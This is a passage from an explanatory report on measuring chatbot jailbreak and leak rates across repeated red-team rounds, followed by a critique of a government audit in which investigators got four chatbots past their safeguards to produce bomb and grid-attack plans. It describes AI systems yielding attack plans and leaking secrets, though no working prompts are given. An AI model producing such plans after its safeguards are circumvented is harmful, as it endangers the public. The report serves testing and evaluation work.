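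They also sent the smaller model 160 other requests without a jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at the highest temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating a plain request seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

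### A false improvement

Suppose the railway has 60 requests for the discount code. Twenty of them obtain the code one time in five, and the other 40 never do. In spring, testers try each request ten times and count it as a failure if any of the ten conversations reveals the code. On average, about 18 requests count as failures, or 30 per cent. In autumn the budget is smaller, so the testers try each request once, and about four count as failures, or 7 per cent.

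The railway announces that leaks have fallen by more than three-quarters, although the chatbot has not changed. The difference in the number of attempts caused the drop. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The two rounds used the same requests and success criteria but different conditions, so their rates estimate different things. Switching from single messages to longer conversations could mislead the railway in the same way, since Cisco found that the two methods rank models differently.

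The railway can correct this error if it kept a record of every conversation. On average, 40 of the 600 spring conversations leaked the code, which is also 7 per cent. If the railway recorded only whether each request ever failed, it can't recover that percentage.

A judge can produce a false improvement even when the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose the updated chatbot leaks the code in 10 per cent of conversations instead of 7, but puts spaces between the characters in half of those leaks. A program that searches for the exact code misses the spaced versions and reports 5 per cent, so the chatbot appears to have improved when it has become worse. To prevent this, testers should read a sample of the new version's replies before trusting the old judge. They should also save all outputs, so that they can rescore the old ones whenever they change the judge.

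### When the attacker changes too

In a published case, the success rate rose between rounds and the cause is uncertain. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an automated attacker with two attack methods against three Anthropic models, making 15,652 attempts on each. The attacks succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2 per cent against its successor, Fable 5.1.

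Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models, with a newer attacking model. The rise from 2.7 to 8.2 per cent could therefore come from a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both. Franco acknowledges that attacking Fable 5 again with the new attacker would settle the question, but did not do so.

Franco gives two main reasons to think that the target model became weaker. The first is that a stronger attacker should improve both methods about equally, but the success rate rose from 0.4 to 7.6 per cent for one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request once, and only from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent for a method that searches through many versions. This is not very convincing, because an attacker with one chance depends more on writing well than one that can try again. The second reason is that the search method's success rate on child-safety requests roughly halved,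 which a stronger attacker cannot explain. That is good evidence that the model changed, but it does not show how much of the rise elsewhere came from the attacker.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Five AI judges voted on each apparent success, and Franco required four votes to count it. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Opus 4.8. If one vote had been enough, Fable 5.1 would have been slightly harder to break, at 9.9 against 10.4 per cent. If an institution changed its voting rule between rounds, that change alone could reverse its conclusion.

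### How large a change can a round detect?

Even a fair comparison may use too few prompts to detect a real change. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 3,679 independent prompts in each round. That gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Detecting a change in either direction takes about 4,670 prompts in each round. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance of detecting the fall is about 23 per cent.

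The formula behind the figure of 3,679 is

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two rounds. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Fall in the failure rate | Independent trials needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 2% to 1% | 1,824 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 711 |
| 10% to 5% | 341 |
| 20% to 10% | 155 |
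| 40% to 20% | 62 |

The written set from the earlier sections gives the railway 360 attack conversations per round, six for each of 60 requests. With the correlation of 0.26 assumed there, these are equivalent to about 157 independent conversations. The railway can therefore detect a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, but probably not one from 10 to 5 per cent.

A small institution can learn more from the same conversations by comparing the rounds request by request. Suppose that 20 of the 60 requests leaked the code at least once in spring and 11 did in autumn. An exact test that treats the rounds as separate samples gives about a 5 per cent chance of a fall at least that large if nothing has changed. Suppose also that 12 requests stopped leaking and three started. If nothing had changed, a request would be as likely to start as to stop, and the chance of at least 12 of the 15 stopping would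 be 1.8 per cent. This comparison is more sensitive because it removes the differences between easy and hard requests, but it works only if the testers used the same requests, with the same number of attempts, in both rounds.

Known failures are even easier to track, because the techniques that cause them start with high success rates. If a technique worked 30 per cent of the time, nine runs in which it never works are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is now lower. A small institution can therefore find out whether known weaknesses persist and whether there has been a large change overall, but it can't show that a rare failure has become rarer. Kaur recommends deciding in advance the smallest change that the test should detect, which would stop the railway from presenting "no significant change" as proof of stability.

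### What to repeat and what to replace

Repeated rounds need some parts that stay the same, so that results can be compared, and others that change as attackers' methods change. The table shows how the railway could divide a two-day round among four testers, allowing one minute for each scripted conversation.

| Part of the round | Scripted conversations | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core: 120 attack prompts and 60 harmless controls, three times each | 540 | 9 |
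| Past failures: six known techniques, 20 requests each | 120 | 2 |
| Positive control: the 120 attack prompts once, and one four-hour search | 120 | 6 |
| Archived version: the 120 attack prompts once, and 60 prompts using the latest attacks | 180 | 3 |
| New attacks: live probing, nine hours per tester | None | 36 |
| Confirming, measuring and scoring new failures | Varies | 8 |
| Total | 960 or more | 64 |

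Only the fixed core should produce a trend line. Its prompts, accounts, number of attempts and scoring rules stay the same, and the railway keeps the prompts unpublished. A core still goes out of date. Franco made about 47,000 attempts against each of two models with old disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it up, and fewer than two in a thousand worked. A core of such tricks would give near-zero success rates in every round, whatever happened to the chatbot's other weaknesses. When the railway replaces its core, it should run both versions for one round so readers can tell how much of any jump comes from the new prompts.

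Gray Swan combines fixed and changing tests on a larger scale, with 17 private benchmarks and 19 public competitions so far. It also publishes a log of changes, which helps readers avoid comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark.

Live probing will produce different attacks each time, so the railway should report findings from it separately. Ten new failures in July after five in January may only mean that the July testers were better. The positive control, a weakened copy of the chatbot, helps to check for such differences between testers. If testers broke the weakened copy in January but not in July, a clean July result is weak evidence that the real chatbot has improved.

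An archived version lets the railway separate changes in the product from changes in the attacks, which Franco could not do. Suppose that the tests give these success rates:

| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's chatbot | 5% | 15% |
| This year's chatbot | 1% | 6% |

This year's attacks succeed 15 per cent of the time against the archived version of the railway's chatbot and 6 per cent against the current one, so the chatbot has become much harder to break. But passengers also have better attacks available, so the code is no safer than it was a year ago. Without the archived version, the railway would compare last year's 5 per cent with this year's 6 and conclude that its chatbot had become slightly worse.

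Old versions are not always available. The simplest solution is to require the supplier by contract to keep one in a test environment. Anyone can store a model with public weights. Some closed models remain available on other companies' services after their developer withdraws them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. But the same model can behave differently on another company's service. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so testers can confirm that they are using the same version as before.

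### When to run an extra round

Repeating the exercise on a fixed schedule is not enough, because the supplier may replace the model the day after a round ends. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require a full re-evaluation after a large shift in abilities, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Companies would also have to update their documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour and disclose changes to components such as filters or tools. The thresholds in the proposal are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may tune their products to any fixed set of test prompts.

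An outside institution cannot impose these duties, but it can use similar triggers for its own work.

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version | The fixed core, every past failure and a few hours of live probing |
| New tool, such as the power to change bookings | A new threat model and live attacks on that tool |
| New published attack | The core requests rewritten to use it, on the current and archived versions |
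| Incident involving real users | The incident itself, then variations on it |
| Unexplained change in a weekly check | Past failures first, then the core if they have changed |

New attacks, such as the automated jailbreak technique that AISI published in February 2026, justify an extra round. So does giving the system a new tool, but this trigger is the easiest to neglect because the old prompts may give the same results as before. For example, a chatbot with a new tool for cancelling bookings can pass every test about discount codes and still let a user cancel someone else's ticket.

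The weekly check can be a script that sends a few dozen fixed prompts and counts the refusals. Its threshold should be strict, because a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will cause two or three unnecessary rounds a year, while a 1 per cent rate will cause about one every two years.

Permission to test needs to cover the repeat rounds. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. An institution that loses its account after the second round can't run later rounds to compare with the first two.

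### Frequent short rounds or rare long ones

Suppose four testers each have eight working days a year, or 256 hours altogether. Each full round uses 28 hours on everything except live probing, so more rounds leave less time to look for new attacks. The next table shows how long a new weakness would go undetected on average if it appears at a random time and the testers start from scratch in each round.

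| Rounds per year | Live probing per round | Easy weakness (10 hours to find on average) | Hard weakness (two steps, 20 hours each on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of one day | 4 hours | 3.8 months | about 7 years |
| Four of two days | 36 hours | 1.6 months | 4.1 months |
| Two of four days | 100 hours | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |
| One of eight days | 228 hours | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

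One-day rounds are the worst at finding the hard weakness, because testers spend most of their time on the repeated parts and almost never reach the second step. Quarterly rounds find the easy weakness fastest and take only slightly longer than half-yearly ones to find the hard one. The exact times depend on invented discovery rates, and testers who keep good notes would not have to start from scratch. But a very short round that has to include all the parts is clearly a poor use of time, so checks between the main rounds should cover only the fixed core and past failures.

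### Automation and new testers

Automation makes frequent rounds quicker to prepare. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that sets up and runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language. They report that it cuts weeks of work to hours and had a success rate of about 85 per cent against Meta's Llama Scout. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes the software, and a test on one openly available model is limited evidence. Still, faster preparation helps a repeated programme more than a single exercise.

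Unlike a person, an automated attacker can also stay exactly the same between exercises. If the railway stores a copy of an openly available attacking model and its settings, it can run the same attacker in January and October. The attacker does not need many steps to be useful, since more than half of the recorded successes in Franco's search attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step.

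But an attacker that never changes becomes outdated, and suppliers may learn to block it, so the railway still needs human testers. People who have tested the chatbot three times know it well, but they may keep returning to their old ideas. Replacing two of the four testers each time would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in new ideas. The newcomers should work for the first few hours without seeing the list of past failures, so that they don't copy it.

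The railway could therefore use automated tests for the fixed core and past failures, and reserve people for live probing and checking what the programs flag. AISI offers a free tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough. A tool like this can save time, but the stopping rule must be the same in every round.

### A one-year plan

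The railway could hold its main rounds in January, April, July and October, at 64 hours each. Another 64 hours in reserve would cover three extra rounds of 16 hours and four half-day retests of fixes. The total is 320 hours, or ten working days for each of four testers.

Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak in February, and two testers spend a day applying it to the core requests on the current and archived chatbots. In May the supplier switches to a new model, which triggers the second extra round. The third is still unused in October, so the railway adds its 16 hours to the live probing in the October round. Each quarter the railway also archives the version it tested. It records every extra round and the reason for it, because readers might otherwise think it tested more often in spring because it expected better results.

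Over the year, the main rounds produce 16 live campaigns and at least 3,840 scripted conversations, including 1,440 with the core attack prompts. If all 16 campaigns are clean and the testers work independently, the railway can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 17 per cent of similar testers would get the code within nine hours. After one clean round of four campaigns, the limit is 53 per cent. The railway can combine the four rounds only if the chatbot stayed the same all year. In this example the supplier replaced the model in May, so the railway can use only the eight campaigns since then, which support a limit of 31 per cent.

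The railway should also keep the weakened copy the same in every round, so it can combine the results of the searches into a better estimate of how often its testers succeed.

### Do findings lead to fixes?

Reporting a failure does not ensure that the company will fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that AI companies listen to established testers but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee action. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Companies can act much faster, and the law firm Burges Salmon reports that after CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

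The railway should record when it reported each failure, when the supplier replied, when the supplier said it had fixed the problem and when a retest confirmed the fix. The statistics should include unrepaired failures. If the supplier fixes four failures after 3, 8, 15 and 40 days, and two others are still open after 90 days, the average for the repaired failures is 16.5 days, but the median for all six is 27.5 days, and the supplier may never fix the remaining two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish such times for each model. They also warn that some companies' reporting programmes require confidentiality agreements that cover even repaired flaws. An institution that intends to publish its retests should not sign such an agreement.

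A retest has to go beyond the exact prompt in the report. Suppose that testers find the technique in which a passenger asks for help with a form, and it works on 6 of 20 new requests. They send the supplier ten of these requests as examples and keep the other ten private. After the repair, they test four things:

1. The original prompt, 20 times. If it still works, the supplier has not fixed even the reported case.

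2. The ten private requests, with ten newly written ones that use the same technique. If 5 of the 20 still work, the supplier has probably blocked only the wording it received. If none work, the fix is broader, since a fall from 6 to 0 would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

3. The same technique in another language and through any other route into the product, such as a voice assistant. A filter on English text may not cover these.

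4. Twenty harmless requests for help with forms. If the chatbot now refuses them, the supplier has stopped the leak by making the product less useful.

After twenty clean conversations, the technique may still work, with a success rate that could be as high as 14 per cent. Getting that limit below 5 per cent takes 59 clean conversations in total, about an hour's work, which is worthwhile for a serious failure.

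Suppliers may object that it is unreasonable to expect a broad repair. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. An institution can leave this dispute unsettled and use the private requests to check what a particular repair has achieved.

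The programme should keep testing for past failures even after a successful retest, because an update can undo a repair. A shrinking list of open failures also does not mean that the product will resist new attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which remained vulnerable to new techniques after several cycles of attack and repair.

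## Judging a finished exercise: the US audit office's test of four chatbots

Most people who have to act on a red-team exercise took no part in it and must judge it from the published report. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) covert test of four chatbots is a useful example. GAO dated its report, GAO-27-108814, 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. The test proves something important about all four products, but some conclusions people drew from it go well beyond what its design can support.

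### How GAO ran the test

GAO set out to describe how people can use commercially available AI for malicious purposes. Most of the design suits this question, which is about what is possible. After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It used usage statistics to identify the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, tested each platform once that spring, and labelled them A to D in the published results.

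*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a company founder's commentary on the report, adds details of the procedure. The investigators used individual accounts and undercover personas that looked like ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. A test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

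The investigators started with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised in response to each system's answers, and every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that none of the platforms produced a plan.

The prompts triggered safeguards in every test, and GAO bypassed them with what it calls common techniques, which it sensibly did not publish. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who according to Brinsa included a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. The investigators visited suggested locations but built nothing, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

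### What the four successes prove

In spring 2026, a determined tester with an ordinary customer account could get information from each of these products that GAO judged usable for an attack. One genuine instance per product is enough to prove that. GAO did not need a positive control, because every test found a failure. Whether the models detected signs of a test also matters little, because if that made them more careful, they would have been easier to break otherwise.

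The expert checks make this stronger evidence than most red-team findings, which often show only that a model produced harmful-looking text. But the finding is only as reliable as the experts. Suppose they always approve a workable plan and wrongly approve one unworkable plan in ten. If none of the four plans worked, the experts would approve all four only one time in 10,000. If only one plan failed, they would do so one time in ten. The claim that at least some of the products gave workable plans is therefore much more secure than the claim that all four did. These figures assume the experts' errors are independent, but one person may have made the same mistake about both bomb plans. GAO could have measured the error rate by mixing in a few plans with a deliberate fatal flaw.

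GAO also defines "viable" narrowly. By its definition, which Brinsa quotes, a plan is viable if someone could probably act on it using what the chatbot supplied, whether or not the attack would achieve its aim. In the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reports that investigators found roads in the wrong places in one case and walls that would have blocked the view in another. These mistakes don't refute GAO's finding, but they show that a user could not trust the output without checking it.

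### Why there is no failure rate

Four successes out of four are weak evidence of a success rate near 100 per cent. Suppose first that GAO had drawn the four chatbots at random from a large market. If its testers could break a share *x* of that market, the chance of four successes in a row would be *x*⁴. This equals 5 per cent when *x* is about 0.47, so GAO could say with 95 per cent confidence only that its testers would succeed against at least 47 per cent of the chatbots in that market.

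GAO chose the four most-used chatbots, not a random sample. They come from large developers and may have better safeguards than a small company's app. The true share for the whole market could well be higher than 47 per cent, but this test cannot establish any minimum.

The figures are even weaker for narrower questions. The table gives the 95 per cent lower bound for each question, treating every test as an independent campaign.

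| Question | Successes | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| How many chatbots in a large market could the testers break, if GAO had drawn these four at random? | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| How many could they break in the bomb scenario alone, on the same assumption? | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| How often would a repeat test of one particular product succeed? | 1 of 1 | 5% |

The last row is the one that matters to a company or its customers, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about the market. One successful attempt shows that Platform A can fail, but not how often. Another team trying the same thing might succeed nearly every time or only one time in twenty.

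The finding that each plan took under 12 hours has similar limits, and it does not show that a novice could do the same. If all four platforms were equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every hour, the average time for testers like GAO's could still be as high as 19 hours. Other people might take much longer. The investigators pretended to know little about AI but still had their skills as testers, and the 12 hours presumably exclude their preparation time. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

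### Why there is no ranking

Suppose testers would break one chatbot in 95 per cent of campaigns and another in 50 per cent. If they ran one campaign against each, they would break both almost half the time, and in those cases the two chatbots would look equally weak.

Differences in the plans are no better a basis for ranking. GAO's summary table shows that both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans suggested only a season. The difference may come from the platforms, but it could just as easily come from the scenarios, since no platform faced both. Random assignment stopped GAO from giving each platform the scenario it was likely to handle worst, but with only one test per platform, it cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of the scenario.

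Anonymous results also prevent readers from ranking the platforms by name, and attackers from learning which chatbot to use for which purpose. Customers lose some information they might want, but very little, because each platform was tested only once.

The results can't be generalized to other products, or to other harms such as bad medical advice or leaks of private data. GAO deliberately chose two severe scenarios, and developers may protect against these more or less heavily than against other harms.

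### Did the chatbots help more than a search engine?

GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". This is the closest its summary comes to comparing the platforms with ordinary research. The summary describes no group of people trying to produce the same plans with a search engine, so "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate, not a measurement.

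The missing comparison affects what the finding means for public safety, because GAO would have obtained the same four successes whether breaking the chatbot's safeguards saved a person a little time or a lot. If a person with a search engine would need 15 hours to produce an equally good plan, breaking the safeguards would save perhaps a few hours. If the same person would need six weeks of full-time work, or 240 hours, it would save more than 200.

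The test shows only that the safeguards did not prevent this help. Measuring how much easier the chatbots make an attack would require other evidence. They plausibly save an attacker a lot of work, because language models are good at collecting scattered information and adapting it to a user's situation.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic accepted that testers who persist and disguise their purpose can extract harmful material from a chatbot, but told GAO that it could not verify the findings, according to Mascaro. That admission covers nearly everything the test proves. The objection about verification is reasonable because GAO ran the test once, but it is not a reason to think the result is wrong. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. The best way to settle the matter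 would be for GAO to give each company the full record of the test on its chatbot, and for someone outside the company to repeat that test.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them. About seven months did pass between the tests and the report's release, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched after GAO had finished its tests. SpaceXAI said that it "continues to work diligently" on safety, which nobody can check. All four companies told GAO that they had made improvements since the spring, as ABC News also reports, but only a new test could show whether those improvements would stop testers like GAO's.

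OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9 per cent) fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That low rate could still be consistent with a successful attack plan, because OpenAI counted individual replies while GAO judged what its investigators had at the end of the conversation. An attacker may need only three bad replies, and replies that are acceptable individually may be dangerous when combined. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, using its own current policy as the standard.

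The 325 replies amount to one campaign, and it succeeded. Brinsa rightly points out that a review based on refusal rates would have scored this exercise well. A company that wants to answer GAO should report how often whole campaigns fail to produce a usable plan.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Journalists disagreed about how to describe the result. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-run comparison of 11 outlets, contrasts GAO's written account with remarks by Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of information technology and cybersecurity. GAO wrote that the safeguards reacted and that its investigators circumvented them, while Walsh said the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies".

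Both descriptions are accurate, but Walsh's better answers GAO's question. The safeguards are meant to keep the plan from the user, and in all four tests the user got it. Some of the reactions also came too late to prevent this. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. Late suspension can still be useful if the company also warns the police, but checking that would require a different test.

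The Stochastic Parrot lists three caveats from GAO: the details were not novel, GAO tested each platform once, and the sample was not statistically significant. The last is loosely worded, since significance applies to results rather than samples, but GAO is right to warn against generalising. It is less careful in concluding that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to national and economic security". Showing that a risk is growing would take two comparable rounds of tests, or evidence from outside the test, and GAO ran only one round.

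### What Senator Hassan concluded

Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the study, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. She said the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical" and that, if Congress does not act, the question is "when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack (Mascaro quotes both).

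The test partly supports the first statement. It shows that the safeguards can be beaten in practice, but the government investigators who beat them had no intention of attacking anyone. Real cases support the statement better. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

The second statement is a forecast, and GAO's test provides almost no evidence for it. Making it would require knowing how many people want to carry out a major attack, how many of them lack a plan, how often the police would stop them, and how much a new law would change. Still, proof that all four of the most-used chatbots could produce such plans is a good enough reason to question the companies at the hearing, even without a failure rate.

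### An earlier test of three platforms

The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) describes a similar exercise from a few months earlier. Between August and December 2025, its analysts tried one jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms. They asked about attacking critical infrastructure, building explosive devices, targeting law enforcement and finding weaknesses at the US border. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic.

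This design is broader than GAO's because it tested each platform on several harms. If it tested each on all four, there were 12 combinations, and the analysts succeeded in every one. These are not 12 independent trials, because a strategy that works on a platform is likely to work there for several topics. GAO's investigators, however, could adapt to each system, and GAO checked much more thoroughly whether the plans would work.

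The Center for Internet Security also thinks the information is probably available through ordinary research, so neither exercise shows that the chatbots revealed anything secret. Its analysts predict, with moderate confidence, that models are unlikely to become much safer while remaining fully useful for legitimate purposes. Their test can't support that prediction, because it covers one period and one strategy. AISI needed far longer to break the newer of the two models it timed, which is some evidence against the prediction. The two exercises do support each other on a narrower point, since different teams using different methods both found that leading chatbots could give this kind of help.

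### Ten questions for any red-team report

A reviewer can ask these questions about any published exercise. A missing answer limits the claims the reviewer should accept, but it does not make the work worthless.

| Question | If the report does not answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the testers want to show that a failure is possible, how often it happens, or that it is rare? | Accept only that the reported failures are possible. |
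| 2. How skilled were the real testers, whatever role they played? | Do not assume that a beginner would get the same result. |
| 3. How did the organisers choose the products and harms? | Do not extend the result to any others. |
| 4. Which version, account type and dates does each result cover? | Treat the result as historical. |
| 5. When would testing have stopped if nothing had turned up? | Give little weight to any clean result. |
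| 6. How many independent campaigns did each product face for each harm? | Ignore percentages and rankings. |
| 7. Who decided what counted as a failure, and how often are they wrong? | Ask to see a sample of the outputs, in confidence if necessary. |
| 8. Has a second person reproduced the failure? | Treat it as seen once. |
| 9. What could the same attacker have done without the product? | Do not conclude that the product increased the danger. |
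| 10. Has anyone retested since the developer made changes? | Accept neither "still broken" nor "fixed". |

GAO's test does well on the third and fifth questions and on the first half of the seventh. Its main gaps are in the sixth, ninth and tenth.

### The test that would fill the gaps

To compare the products, GAO would need to test every platform in both scenarios several times. Seven testers could each attack all eight combinations of platform and scenario once, in a random order so that no platform is always attacked after testers have practised on the others. That makes 56 campaigns, or 14 per platform. This is roughly enough, by the formula in the section on repeated exercises, to distinguish a platform that testers break 90 per cent of the time from one that they break half the time. If testers broke a platform in all 14 campaigns, the lower bound on its failure rate would be about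 81 per cent, compared with 5 per cent after one success in one campaign. This treats the campaigns as independent, which is only approximately true when the same people test each platform twice.

If nearly every campaign succeeds, counting successes will not distinguish the platforms, so the testers should also record how long each campaign took. With 14 recorded times per platform, and assuming a constant chance of success per hour, they could probably detect a difference if one platform took about two and a half times as long to break as another. Under GAO's limit of 24 hours per campaign, each tester would work at most 192 hours, or 24 working days.

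The comparison with web search needs different people, because testers who have seen a chatbot's plan can't forget it. GAO could randomly give half of them a chatbot and the other half a search engine with its AI answers switched off. The same experts would score all the plans without knowing which group wrote each one. About 16 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 60 per cent in the share who produce a viable plan, though the formula behind this estimate is rough for such small groups. GAO would have to run this part under strict security, or use a harmless planning task of similar difficulty and accept a less direct answer.

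A smaller test could be ready much sooner. Running each of the four current products through both scenarios once, with the same 24-hour limit, would take investigators at most 192 hours, or six working days for a team of four. Eight campaigns would still be too few to rank the products or estimate a failure rate, but they would show whether the current products can still produce such plans and whether each platform can fail in the scenario it did not face in the spring.
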